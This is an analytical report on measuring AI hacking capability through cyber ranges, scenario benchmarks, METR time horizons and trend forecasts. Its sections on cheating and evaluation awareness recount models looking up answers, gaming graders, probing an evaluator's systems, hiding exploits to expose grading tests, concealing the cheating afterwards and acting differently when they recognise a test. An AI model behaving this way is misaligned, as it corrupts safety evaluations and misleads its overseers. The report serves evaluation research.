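A model that can build an exploit can't necessarily carry out an attack. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* distinguishes exploitation from "agentic hacking", which also includes exploring a network and moving from one machine to another. Testers measure agentic hacking in simulated networks.

Two of AISI's ranges are The Last Ones, a 32-step intrusion into a company network, and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The agent gets an objective and has to work out the steps itself. AISI counts full completions and also reports the average number of steps the agent finishes. No model had completed either range before Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so until then only the average could show progress. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt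 on The Last Ones, 40 times the limit on its capture-the-flag tasks.

According to Epoch AI, a model passes one of OpenAI's own 15 ranges if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would pass such a range about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). A pass therefore shows that a model can complete the range, but it is weaker evidence of reliability than AISI's count of successes in ten attempts.

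Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* best illustrates how isolated skills relate to complete attacks, because Irregular tested many of the same models on both. Irregular's staff start each scenario with a real incident and work out what the attackers decided at each point and what they needed to know or have first. They turn this into a tree of possible routes, then build a new network where a model can follow those routes. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the model may have to deceive, and monitoring tools that react to what it does. The scenarios are kept private, so models can't have seen the answers in training.

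The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight developer Reflection, describes a version of the test with ten scenarios in which the model can issue up to 1,000 commands. The model must produce the exact flag and gets no credit for partial success.

Irregular accepts that no simulation captures all the complexity, defences and human behaviour of a real organisation. The scenarios also don't cover several AI agents working together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes the same point about scenario tests in general, which usually assume that one agent directs everything. An attacker who can coordinate a team of agents might do better than the score suggests.

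### Whether the isolated scores were a warning

Irregular's isolated tasks each test one skill, such as analysing code, attacking a network service or avoiding detection. Models scored near zero on the hardest tasks until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributed this to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds.

The ability to complete whole attacks came later than the isolated skills. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the model did well on isolated tasks but finished no scenario. It could use the individual techniques but couldn't reliably put them in order, keep track of what had changed and recover when something failed, which Irregular called the "composition gap". Irregular found much the same with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. That model often found a plausible way into the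 network but then lost track of what it was doing.

Two months later, GPT-5.5 completed scenarios in about a quarter of its attempts. The table shows average success rates for four OpenAI models. Irregular published all of these rates except GPT-5.5's scenario score, which comes from jc-aiwiki's copy of Epoch AI's table.

| Model | Finding and exploiting flaws | Attacking networks | Avoiding detection | Complete scenarios |
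|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 80% | 79% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 86% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 100% | 54% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 98% | 56% | 28% |

The isolated scores were a warning in that they showed the direction of progress. Around the end of 2025, when models had just begun to solve the hard isolated tasks, Irregular advised against relying on them to stay weak at long attacks. It said that gains on narrow tasks could add up to real intrusions once someone combined them with good tools and coordination. This proved right within months. The same copy of Epoch AI's table lists 9% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026 according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

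Nobody could have predicted the date from those scores, however, and Irregular, which wrote of "genuine uncertainty about the timescales involved", didn't try. One difficulty is that nobody outside Irregular knew how many steps had to succeed in a scenario. If a scenario needed 20 successes in a row, for example, each as likely as success on an average isolated task, a model that succeeds on 80% of isolated tasks would finish 1% of scenarios, and one that succeeds on 92% would finish 19%. If the scenario needed only ten successes, the same improvement would take the model from 11% to 43%. The same isolated scores can therefore lead to very different forecasts, depending on the number of steps.

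The calculation also wrongly assumes that the isolated tasks measure everything a scenario requires. According to Irregular, the models couldn't sustain a long operation, and no isolated task tests that ability. GPT-5.2-Codex finished no scenarios and GPT-5.5 finished a quarter, yet their average scores for avoiding detection were almost the same. Small differences in the table mean little because Irregular didn't run all the models in the same way. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex had a web search tool and ran in OpenAI's own software, while GPT-5.2-Codex used Irregular's scaffold.

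A model can also be strong at isolated skills without being able to complete an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 for technical depth on isolated tasks but solved no scenario. Reflection's results for a group of open-weight models in late 2026 look similar. The two best solved 31 of 50 Irregular challenges, but the group solved few of the scenarios. Anyone who took high scores on isolated tasks as a sign that these models would soon complete attacks would have been wrong, at least for a while.

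Even scores of 0% are uncertain. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5.2 a score of 0% on complete scenarios, but Irregular says in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that GPT-5.2 performed better on them. Irregular may have retested GPT-5.2 with a better scaffold, or the scenarios may have changed. In its report on GPT-5.2-Codex, it had warned that other scaffolds might be needed to find the model's upper limit. If a new scaffold explains the difference, GPT-5.2 could already complete some scenarios when its published score was 0%.

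A measure between the isolated tasks and the complete scenarios would have helped. Irregular's design includes "path-level" tests, in which the model carries out several linked steps but not a whole campaign, but the published scores for the two Codex models cover only isolated tasks and complete scenarios. Irregular saw that GPT-5.3-Codex often completed the early stages of an attack, but reported this in words rather than as a score. If it had published the average number of stages completed, as AISI does for its ranges, outsiders could have followed a trend while the headline score was still zero.

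Once models began to score above zero, their scores rose quickly. Epoch AI lists 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 76.3% for that model and 61.7% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. These are success rates averaged over attempts, so they understate what a persistent attacker might manage. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28% but solved 7 of its 11 scenarios at least once.

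Scores from different companies may not be comparable on this test. Irregular told Epoch AI in the spring that they were, but Anthropic's November table carries a note that each developer's scores come from different tasks. Scores rose even within a single company, from 0% to 28% for OpenAI's models and from 29.2% to 76.3% for Anthropic's Mythos models.

### Coding skill as a precursor

Testers also look for early signs of hacking ability in tests that involve no hacking. In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets an open-source project's code and a description of a real problem, and it succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. METR's RE-Bench compares the model's results on open-ended machine-learning research problems with those of human experts. FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition, has stricter quality requirements. The model must solve difficult programming tasks with code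 that meets the standards of a well-run codebase. None of these tests includes an opponent or requires the model to stay hidden.

The case for treating coding ability as a precursor to hacking ability rests mostly on common sense. An exploit is a program, and finding a flaw means reading someone else's code closely enough to notice what they missed. Long programming jobs also require a model to keep track of a changing system and recover from its own mistakes, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed to do this in Irregular's scenarios. Reworr and colleagues expected hacking to develop as software engineering had, with models mastering the tests before autonomous coding agents arrived.

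AISI's results fit this view. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Hacking scores rose over the same period. The Decoder reports that when GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, AISI concluded that hacking ability was a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

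The Beam report describes a model that Reflection built mainly for coding, reasoning and work as an agent. Reflection tried to remove exploits, malware and other practical attack material from the training data, and trained the model to refuse requests for it. Beam still solved 9 of 14 easy hacking challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. Some attack material may have slipped through the filter, but the result suggests that a developer can't keep a model from learning basic hacking skills simply by leaving hacking out of the training data.

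Coding scores are less useful for judging how well a particular model can hack. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now too close to the maximum to show much difference between models. Mythos 5 scores only seven points higher than Opus 4.8 (95.5% against 88.6%; R&D World, 2026), but it completes more than twice as many of Irregular's scenarios. FrontierCode 2.0 separates models better. Three Anthropic models from the second half of 2026 rank in the same order on it as on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks. They score 32.4%, 45.5% and 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, and 61.7%, 67.6% and 76.3% on CyScenarioBench.

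That order doesn't always hold between models from different companies. GPT-5.5 scored well below Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test similar to SWE-bench Verified (58.6% against 69.2%), but higher on CyScenarioBench (26% against 16.6%). The CyScenarioBench gap might exist because the two models were tested on different scenarios, but GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher on CyberGym, which draws on a public set of flaws. Using SWE-bench Pro to decide which of the two models needed stronger protection against hackers would probably have led to the wrong choice.

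## What makes test scores too low or too high

Irregular's 0% scores for OpenAI's early Codex models may reflect what those models could do or how Irregular tested them. Researchers have measured several of the errors that make scores too low or too high, and some are large enough to change when a warning comes.

### Small budgets and weak scaffolds

Testers usually give an agent a token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write during one attempt. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through an attack fails, even if it would have succeeded with more.

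Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured how much a model's token budget affects its score. It tested models on 291 hacking tasks and calculated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the extra tokens raised the time horizon as much as about ten months of progress would.

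An error of that size can delay a warning. Suppose a developer had planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete eight-hour tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex would have seemed far from that level when tested with the smaller token budget, even though it passed that level with the larger one. An attacker who can pay for more tokens could also use a larger budget than the testers did.

AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens even though it knows the limit makes models look weaker than they are. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that if testers gave each new model a larger token budget, they couldn't tell whether a higher score came from the model or from the budget. AISI also needs the limit because without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

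However, a fixed token limit holds back some models more than others. On AISI's cyber ranges, which allow up to 100 million tokens, recent models gain the most from larger budgets, and AISI thinks they would probably improve further with even more. A fixed limit may therefore hide more of each new model's ability than of the last one's and make progress look slower than it is. Lyptus also suspects that its own estimates of the rate of progress are still too low. A low fixed limit is useful for comparing models over time, but judging the present danger requires a separate test with a large budget.

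More tokens don't help every model or every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, the collection of capture-the-flag tasks, rises with spending, but much more for some models than for others. DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing, but the researchers had stopped its attempts at a low limit, so they couldn't tell whether a higher limit would have helped. On a test of defensive work, the most expensive runs weren't necessarily the best.

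Time limits have a similar effect. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break cryptographic schemes. When the researchers gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it solved 47 of the 49 tasks in the first tier, up from 42. They concluded that the model used the extra time to build and run its attacks and showed no new skill in cryptanalysis. The two-hour test had therefore recorded five attacks as failures even though the model was already capable of them. The researchers also expected that a little human help at the end of an attack could raise the results well above what they measured.

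A better scaffold can raise scores too. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computer environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in open-source software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved significantly as a result. Epoch AI retested key models and now leaves the older results off its default graph. Anyone who plotted old and new results together could have mistaken the change in the test for a jump in capability.

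Even the developer's own settings can change a score substantially. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on its internal version of ExploitBench, which is separate from the public test, and later changed the figure to 11.5%. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy, and that it was considering going back to the lower score. The lower score is the better guide to what a customer could do with Sol, while the higher one is the better guide to what the model can do, which matters if someone steals it or misuses it inside the company. The choice of score also affects how large the next model's improvement looks.

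### Contamination and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can make a model look more capable than it is, because the model may remember an answer it couldn't have worked out.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers select 500 problems from an older test. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on the new test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty grading and contamination as the reasons.

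The grading faults made scores too low, because a model could fix the problem it was given and still fail tests it couldn't see. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

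Contamination made scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a specific setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the test. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems.

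These two faults make the scores hard to interpret. The faulty problems that OpenAI identified make up about 16% of the test, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Someone watching coding ability for early signs of hacking ability might have taken this for a slowdown, when the score may just have been nearing that limit. Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%, so it must have passed most of the faulty problems, unless someone had repaired the tests. It may have remembered the answers or guessed what the hidden tests required, but the score alone doesn't show which.

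OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's checks found some contamination in that benchmark too, but the cases were rarer and less serious, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

Tests of secure programming have the same problem. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could write safe code. It confirmed cheating in 38 of 200 results, nearly always because the model had memorised the published fix during training. Endor Labs noted that no instruction to the model can prevent this. Fable 5 also ran out of time more often than any other combination of model and scaffold the company had tested, which lost it points. Its score could therefore have been too high on some problems and too low on others.

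Testers can avoid most contamination by writing new tasks or keeping them private, as Irregular does with its scenarios. But a model can still find the answer during the test.

### Cheating and faulty grading in hacking tests

In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating. It found that GPT-5 had looked up a published solution online in three cases on Cybench, and o3 had done so in one. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left an answer in a configuration file that the models could read.

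In another test, CVE-Bench, the automatic grader was at fault. Models have to use a known software flaw to cause a particular effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with endless random data, and the grader counted this as a success. Several other models also found ways around the intended flaw.

CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests, though failed attempts were much more common. In one comparison, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, and none guessed right. A few false successes hardly change an average over many tasks, but when testers are waiting for the first model to pass a very hard task, a single one could cause a false alarm.

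AISI has since found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model given a task that a set-up mistake had made impossible. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, and AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on cheating.

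Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable. They didn't always admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people read the records of its tests before it publishes a capability score. As far as AISI knows, none of its published scores includes a successful cheat.

AISI says that this checking delays reliable results and that cheating can, in the worst case, invalidate an evaluation. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected. If testers have little time before a model's release, they may have to choose between a quick score that could be wrong and a reliable one that comes too late to affect the release.

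### Saturation

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates models. AISI's hacking tasks include only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time with that limit. Once AISI removed it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time, so these tasks no longer separated the two models.

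These results can't show the limit of either model's ability. AISI says its tasks are too short to reveal how quickly the models become less reliable on longer ones. Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve only 70% of all hacking tasks of this length would have about a 12% chance of being able to solve all six tasks chosen at random (0.7^6 ≈ 0.12).

Saturation also confused the public argument about Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Some commentators said it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that some of them were relying on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests in the first comparisons were also nearly saturated, so they could barely show a difference between the models. On CyberGym, for example, the two were only 1.3 percentage points apart. When Epoch AI included newer and harder tests, such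 as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Mythos Preview came out far ahead at building exploits.

A test can saturate well below 100%. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the software flaws in CyberGym are described too vaguely for a model to know which flaw to use. Testers who don't know the highest achievable score may think models have stopped improving when they have only reached the test's limit.

A saturated test shows that models have mastered its tasks, which can be reason enough to strengthen safeguards. But it can't measure how much more capable the next model is, so harder tests need to be ready before that model arrives.

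### Models that recognise tests

A model can often tell that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from an AI policy institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time when AISI tested it, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 revealed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers who relied on what the model wrote would have missed most of these cases.

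Anthropic has published rates for newer models, based on evidence from inside the model as well as on what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects them from the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced its behaviour. The rate was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages can't be compared with AISI's, which count every test the model recognised, whether or not this affected its choices. cheema complained that Anthropic gave little indication of how the models' behaviour had changed.

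*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correctly describing what the test was about moved the results substantially in one direction, and a false description moved them in the other.

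peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a larger effect from a single added sentence. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one task. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added sentence mentioned behaviour and so gave the model a hint about what the test measured.

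These studies all concern how models behave, and none measures whether recognising a test changes a model's score for hacking or biology. Recognising a test can't give a model a skill it lacks, so the main worry for capability tests is that recognition could make scores too low. If a model deliberately underperformed, a reassuring result would be very weak evidence of safety, which is one reason OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra covers the possibility. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, because models had become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests.

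### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that breaks into a test system by the intended route has shown the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have needed more tokens, a better scaffold or another attempt. GPT-5.5's one imperfect result on AISI's long tasks disappeared when AISI lifted the token limit. Chance can also hide an ability. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

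Because of contamination and cheating, a success doesn't always show real ability. But testers can check a success by reading the record of what the model did or by giving it a new task of the same kind. They have no equivalent check for a failure, because someone else might still get the model to succeed. A verified success on a hard task is therefore much stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety.

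The same caution applies when tests of a model's behavior find no failures. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Testers reply that they can narrow the gap by working harder to elicit a model's abilities. On ExploitBench, for example, Anthropic gave every model up to 300 turns and ran a second version of the test that urged models to keep going if they stopped early. Larger budgets, better scaffolds and repeated attempts serve the same purpose. If a model still fails, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability, though not proof.

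Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting before they are sure. OpenAI applied its safeguards for High cybersecurity capability to GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

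A safety margin works only if it is larger than the error in the test. Suppose ten-hour hacking tasks were the dangerous level, and a developer set its alert at five hours to leave a margin. With two million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 3.1 hours and not triggered the alert, even though it could already do 10.5-hour tasks with ten million tokens.

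## Trend lines: how fast scores rise and how well the trends held

Accurate scores give warning only if testers can predict where they will go next, and percentage scores are poorly suited to showing trends. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score barely moved for months and then jumped past 90%, partly because of faults in the test. METR's time horizons have no fixed ceiling, because they measure models by how long tasks take humans, and testers can always add a longer task.

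### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page it updates as it tests new models.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. (If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

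METR then runs the model six times on each task and reviews suspicious runs for cheating. It fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length. If t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% horizon, one way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is exactly one half, so METR can read the horizon off the fitted curve. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%, which works out as h × 2^(−1.39/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes (50%) and 15 minutes (80%) imply a β of about 0.7. At that steepness, a model with a one-hour horizon still completes about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

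An attacker who can retry may therefore complete some tasks well beyond the horizon, but not all of them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would mainly have helped on the tasks with mixed results.

To get a trend, METR plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date and fits an exponential curve:

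H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, this curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR first estimated D at about seven months.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts about two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. It doesn't mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for two hours. METR's experts came to each task with no background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks.

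### How METR's trend has held

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times on the old and new versions for trends starting in three different years.

| Start of the trend | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

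(The two figures for 2019 match partly because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 and reused their old results.)

A planner using METR's revised figures would get different forecasts depending on where the trend line starts. In one year, horizons would grow 3.6-fold at a doubling time of 196 days, sevenfold at 131 days and about 17-fold at 89 days. Switching to the new tasks also made progress since 2023 look faster, because it raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

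The seven-month trend soon proved too slow. According to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, about half a year earlier than expected on the old trend.

That estimate is shaky because long tasks are the weakest part of METR's test. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had human times for only five. METR's range for the previous model, Opus 4.5, ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, which just included the estimate for Opus 4.6. The range mostly reflects which tasks METR happened to choose, and both models were tested on the same ones, so METR can be more confident that Opus 4.6 was better than about either model's estimate. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake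 in March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary, reports that METR had first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, and that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model hadn't solved them legitimately.

By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's trend therefore had no firm new point for one of the summer's leading models. METR also doesn't test every model, and each evaluation takes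 at least one or two weeks.

METR released a new version with much longer tasks in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the 131 days METR calculated in January for the trend since 2023 and the 89 days it calculated for the trend since 2024. If a work week means 40 hours, Astra's horizon is about twice what the long-run trend of doubling every seven months implied for the end of the year. The more recent trends therefore predicted progress much better than the long-run trend, at least over ten months.

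For the November update, METR also added tasks that require judgement, and the results were less flattering. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may be one reason why Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of their work that the abilities models need for AI research are not only growing fast but also becoming more difficult to measure. The doubling time describes progress on tasks that a computer can check, and it may not apply equally to work without a clear right answer.

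### Time horizons for hacking

In the Lyptus study of hacking tasks, which used ten human experts, horizons doubled every 9.8 months when measured from 2019 and every 5.7 months when measured from 2024. As with METR's figures, the choice of starting year changes the forecast considerably. Horizons would grow 2.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and 4.3-fold at the faster one.

AISI's own series mainly tracks the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A typical result is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's and the model stays within AISI's usual token limit.

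In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. To illustrate how much that revision matters, take a 16-minute horizon and assume that each rate continues unchanged:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time until the horizon is 8 hours |
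|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours | 39 months |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours | 23 months |

The second estimate came only three months after the first, but it would have left a government 16 fewer months to prepare its hospitals before models could do hacking that takes an expert a full day.

AISI tested whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the eight-hour mark 20 to 25 months away. But this check measures only how much each past model affects the estimate. In the spring, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond the 4.7-month trend. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend, and that its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

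AISI can't easily settle this with the same tasks because both models have nearly saturated them. Its ranges are harder, but in May it had only two and didn't use them to calculate time horizons. In its July analysis of open-weight models, AISI described the two models' gains as among the largest it had seen, but didn't give a new doubling time.

METR, Lyptus and AISI have all found faster progress in recent years than in the longer record, so anyone who used the long-run rate would have expected advances later than they came. A sensible planner would use the recent rate and allow for even faster progress. But a trend fitted to a short period depends on few models. AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time covers fewer than four doublings, too few to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a temporary one.

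### Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend

In the spring of 2026, analysts disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was on trend or far ahead of it. If it was on trend, anyone could have predicted its scores by extending the earlier ones. A jump far ahead of the trend would mean that the trend gave too little warning when it mattered most.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index of hacking ability and drew a straight line through the leading models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model with its score would have appeared around November instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

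*How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, fitted a separate trend to the earlier best scores on each test and calculated how many months ahead of that trend each new model was. The median across the tests was only 0.75 months for Mythos Preview and 1.36 months for GPT-5.5. Even at the 90th percentile, Mythos Preview was 2.6 months ahead.

Part of the disagreement comes from using results for different versions of the model. *How good is Mythos?* used AISI's first results for The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. It also marked the model down for never completing Cooling Tower. At the time, AISI had not published its tests of the stronger version, which did better on both ranges. Epoch AI's main estimate is for the stronger version, but it leaves out the Cooling Tower successes because AISI hadn't published the average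 number of steps.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How good is Mythos?* used CyberGym, AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, AISI's range The Last Ones, and a Microsoft test of defensive skills. It presented CyberGym as the strongest evidence against a large jump, since Mythos Preview's score fell almost exactly on the trend line. But CyberGym was nearly saturated, so a model couldn't have scored far above the line. Much of Epoch AI's seven-month estimate comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges. Of these, *How good is Mythos?* included only The Last Ones.

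Taking the median made the difference larger. If five tests showed leads of 0, 0, 1, 8 and 10 months, the median lead would be one month and the average 3.8. A median limits the effect of one extreme result, but if most of the tests are too easy to register a jump, it also discards the evidence from the few that can.

A trend line can also make a gain look larger than it is, as *How good is Mythos?* showed with coding tests. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, ten months ahead of the trend. But faults in that test had held scores nearly still for about a year, so the trend line was almost flat and any real gain looked enormous. On SWE-bench Pro, the lead was about three months, and some of that may have come from memorised answers.

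The size of a jump also depends on whose earlier models form the trend. On Anthropic's index of general ability, which includes only Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview was 5 to 7 months ahead of the trend. *How good is Mythos?* compared its general ability with that of all companies' models and found a lead of 1 to 2 months. A company can make a large jump by its own standards partly by catching up with its rivals.

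Mythos Preview's lead also depends on the date used for it. *How good is Mythos?* dated the other models from their public release, but Mythos Preview from its announcement, because Anthropic hadn't made it generally available. A later date would have reduced or removed its lead. The announcement date is better for judging when the ability existed, but the public release date is better for judging when an ordinary attacker could use it.

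For building exploits, Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing than the other because it covers the stronger version and includes tests on which scores could still rise. The interval is wide, though, and three months ahead would be much less surprising than thirteen. Epoch AI doesn't make the same claim about finding flaws, which it thinks earlier models already did very well.

Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but its best attempt got through 28 of the 32 steps. This was one useful early sign that Mythos Preview could complete a whole attack. Anyone following the best attempts would have known that a full success was close, whichever estimate of the trend was right.

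### What hacking and software trends have in common

AISI compared its 4.7-month doubling time for hacking tasks with METR's results for software tasks. Using METR's 80% horizons for leading models from OpenAI's o1-preview onward, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. At these rates, horizons grow about sixfold a year for hacking and about seven- to eightfold for software.

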